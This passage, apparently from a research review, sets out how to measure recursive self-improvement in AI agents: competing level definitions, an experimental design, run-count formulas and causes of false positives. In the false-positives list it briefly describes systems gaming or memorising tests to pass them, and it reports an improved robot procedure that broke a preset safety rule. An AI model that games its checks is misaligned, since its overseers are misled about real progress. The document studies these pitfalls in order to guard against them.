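L5 also requires an independent evaluator to confirm that each updated improvement procedure beats the previous one when both have the same starting point, experience and budget. Zhou and colleagues found no robot system that had shown this. Yang and Xu concluded that their agent had reached L3, but that the evidence for L4 was unresolved and they had not shown L5. These labels differ from those in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), where L3 means an improver that has been verified as better.

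Liu and colleagues list conditions for comparing improvers fairly, rather than a set of levels. The improvers should start from the same systems, work on independent tasks and have equal budgets, and researchers should separately report the cost of building each one. They also recommend repeated runs, and a fixed outside reference if the system can change its own evaluator.

All three approaches compare systems by the further improvements they can produce with equal resources, and a rising task score is not proof under any of them. They differ mainly in the starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old improver spends $100 to raise its own system from 50 to 54 points. Its successor, given the same starting system and budget, reaches 58. But the successor's own system already scores 60, where progress is harder, and $100 raises it only to 63. The successor is the better improver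 by the standards of L5 and of Liu and colleagues. Sunehag would not count this as recursive gain, because another four points now cost more than $100.

The reverse can also happen. A system might reorganize its own code so that the same improver can edit it with fewer resources. Sunehag could count this as recursive gain, but comparing the improvers from the same starting point would show no difference between them.

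L5 is the strictest standard on autonomy, breadth and safety. It rules out human edits during improvement, whereas Sunehag can treat researchers as part of the system as long as their work is counted. Sunehag would also accept a gain on one narrow task, such as a search program that builds an index and finds each new entry faster. In Yang and Xu's test of L5, harnesses from the updated procedure made the arm touch the table in two episodes, while those from the original procedure never did. This broke the safety rule they had set in advance, but it would not disqualify the gain under the other two approaches.

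L5 fixes the budget for the runs being compared but not the resources spent finding the new procedure. An improver could therefore qualify even if finding it took far more resources than it will ever save. Liu and colleagues would not necessarily reject such an improver, but their separate accounts would show the problem.

### One complete experiment

An experiment can address both sides of the disagreement by giving each improver two starting points:

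1. Let a system improve itself until the original improver, I₀, has led to a successor I₁, and I₁ to a successor I₂. Repeat this in several independent lineages.
2. Freeze all three improvers and give them copies of the same starting system, which should already work properly but have plenty of room to improve.
3. Use the same language model throughout, and give every improver the same budget for model calls, tests and human help.
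4. Let each improver rewrite its copy for several generations, using the same set of tasks to select changes.
5. Score the final systems once on hidden task families, with a grader that took no part in selection.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with each improver starting from its own generation's system.

The common start shows whether each improver is better than the one before. The separate starts show whether the next improvement also takes fewer resources once the system has used up the easy gains. Step 2 should use several starting systems, because an improver may work well only with the kind of system it developed alongside.

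If agents also retrain models, the new model is part of the improver, so using one model throughout would remove the change under test. The old and new models should instead each train copies of the same third model.

Researchers must also decide what belongs to the improver. Han and colleagues assign it the code that makes updates, its own parameters and its memory of earlier improvements, while the starting system keeps its skills and task memory. Even then, an improver can contain hidden task knowledge. In Yang and Xu's first attempt, the agent filled its improvement procedure with operating instructions for one specific robot. Yang and Xu then banned any mention of the robot's tools, parts, objects or movements.

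Han and colleagues also suggest comparing the improvers twice, once with both learning from the same recorded data and once with each collecting its own. The first comparison shows how well they use experience, and the second also reflects how well they choose what to try. Luo and colleagues add a control that removes only what the improver has learned about repairing failures, to measure how much of its advantage comes from that knowledge.

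Any measure of the work needed to find an improvement should include the rejected proposals. AIDE²'s main run accepted seven of 99 proposals, or one in 14. The first two accepted rewrites took six proposals between them, while the last two took 38. Sunehag recommends counting human and machine work separately. If a new improver cuts researchers' work per improvement from ten hours to four but triples the computing time, it speeds up a laboratory that is short of researchers and slows down one that is short of processors.

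### How many runs?

Let s be the standard deviation of final scores across repeated runs, and d the smallest difference worth detecting. The number of runs for each improver, or arm, is about

n = 16(s/d)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d at a 5% significance threshold. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the threshold, 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and the 2 from the noise in both arms.

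| Spread s | Difference d | Runs per arm | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 16 | Both assumed |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 64 | Both assumed |
| 17.6 episodes | 21 episodes | 12 | Both calculated from published robot results |
| 17.6 episodes | 10.5 episodes | 45 | Published spread, assumed difference |

The robot figures come from Yang and Xu's comparison of their original improvement procedure with one that the agent had rewritten. Three new runs of the original procedure produced harnesses that completed 42, 82 and 42 of 99 episodes, while three runs of the rewritten one produced harnesses that completed 79, 84 and 66. The averages differ by 21 episodes, but with this much spread, three runs per procedure are enough to reliably detect only a difference of at least about 41. The estimate of the spread is also rough, because two of the original procedure's runs ended with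 the starting harness unchanged and shared one set of test results.

More test episodes cannot make up for too few runs. When Yang and Xu pooled the episodes, the rewritten procedure had a clear advantage, but a comparison of whole runs gave a one-sided p-value of 0.15. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so even if every run with the new procedure had beaten every run with the old one, the p-value would have been 0.05, or 0.10 for a two-sided test. Most studies have even less evidence about variation between runs. Chen and colleagues found that only 20 of the 90 studies they examined independently evaluated two or more full runs.

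A test for compounding needs still more runs, because it must show that I₂'s advantage over I₁ is larger than I₁'s advantage over I₀. If d is now the difference between those two advantages, each of the three arms needs about three times as many runs, or 48 when s and d are equal. At AIDE²'s pace, a run of 50 proposals takes about four days. Two arms of 16 runs would take about 130 days of running time, and three arms of 48 runs would take about 580, though many runs could go in parallel.

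An experiment counts against upward transfer only if its result is precise enough to rule out any advantage that would matter. A small experiment that finds no clear difference is therefore not evidence of a lasting limit.

### False positives

Even a statistically clear gain can have causes other than a better improver:

- A single edit may have repaired the output format. Hyperagents started mathematics grading with a score of zero for this reason, which made their later gains look larger. The starting system should pass a basic format check before the experiment begins.
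- The new improver may have used more compute. A fair control gives the old improver the same amount of money and lets it make extra attempts. Only 37% of the studies that Chen and colleagues examined had a comparison with a matched budget.
- The underlying model may have become stronger. A company can update a commercial model partway through an experiment, so researchers should record its version and alternate between the arms instead of finishing one before starting the other.
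- The tests may have leaked, or the system may have learned to game them. Sunehag calls a test sound if every output that passes it also meets the real goal. A program that merely stores the answers to the tested inputs can pass an unsound test. Hidden tasks do not help if the final grader shares the biases of the one used for selection. If a search gains 10 points because its grader prefers long answers, and the final grader has half as strong a preference, the measured gain is still 5 points too high. Zhou and colleagues also warn that hidden tests lose their independence if researchers repeatedly use the results to choose between candidates.
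- The winner may have been the luckiest of many noisy runs. Chen and colleagues calculate that a loop testing 99 useless proposals would accept 4.2 of them on average, if each only has to beat the best measured score so far. AIDE²'s three runs accepted between two and seven, so its results on outside benchmarks are much better evidence than the number of accepted rewrites.

A baseline can also score low by chance. Yang and Xu's system adopted the rewritten procedure after its harnesses completed 112 of 144 episodes, compared with 83 for the original. But in an earlier attempt, the original procedure, with almost the same wording, had scored 117. The best check is to run both procedures again. Chen and colleagues also recommend running the same loop with shuffled feedback, which measures how large a gain selection can produce by chance.
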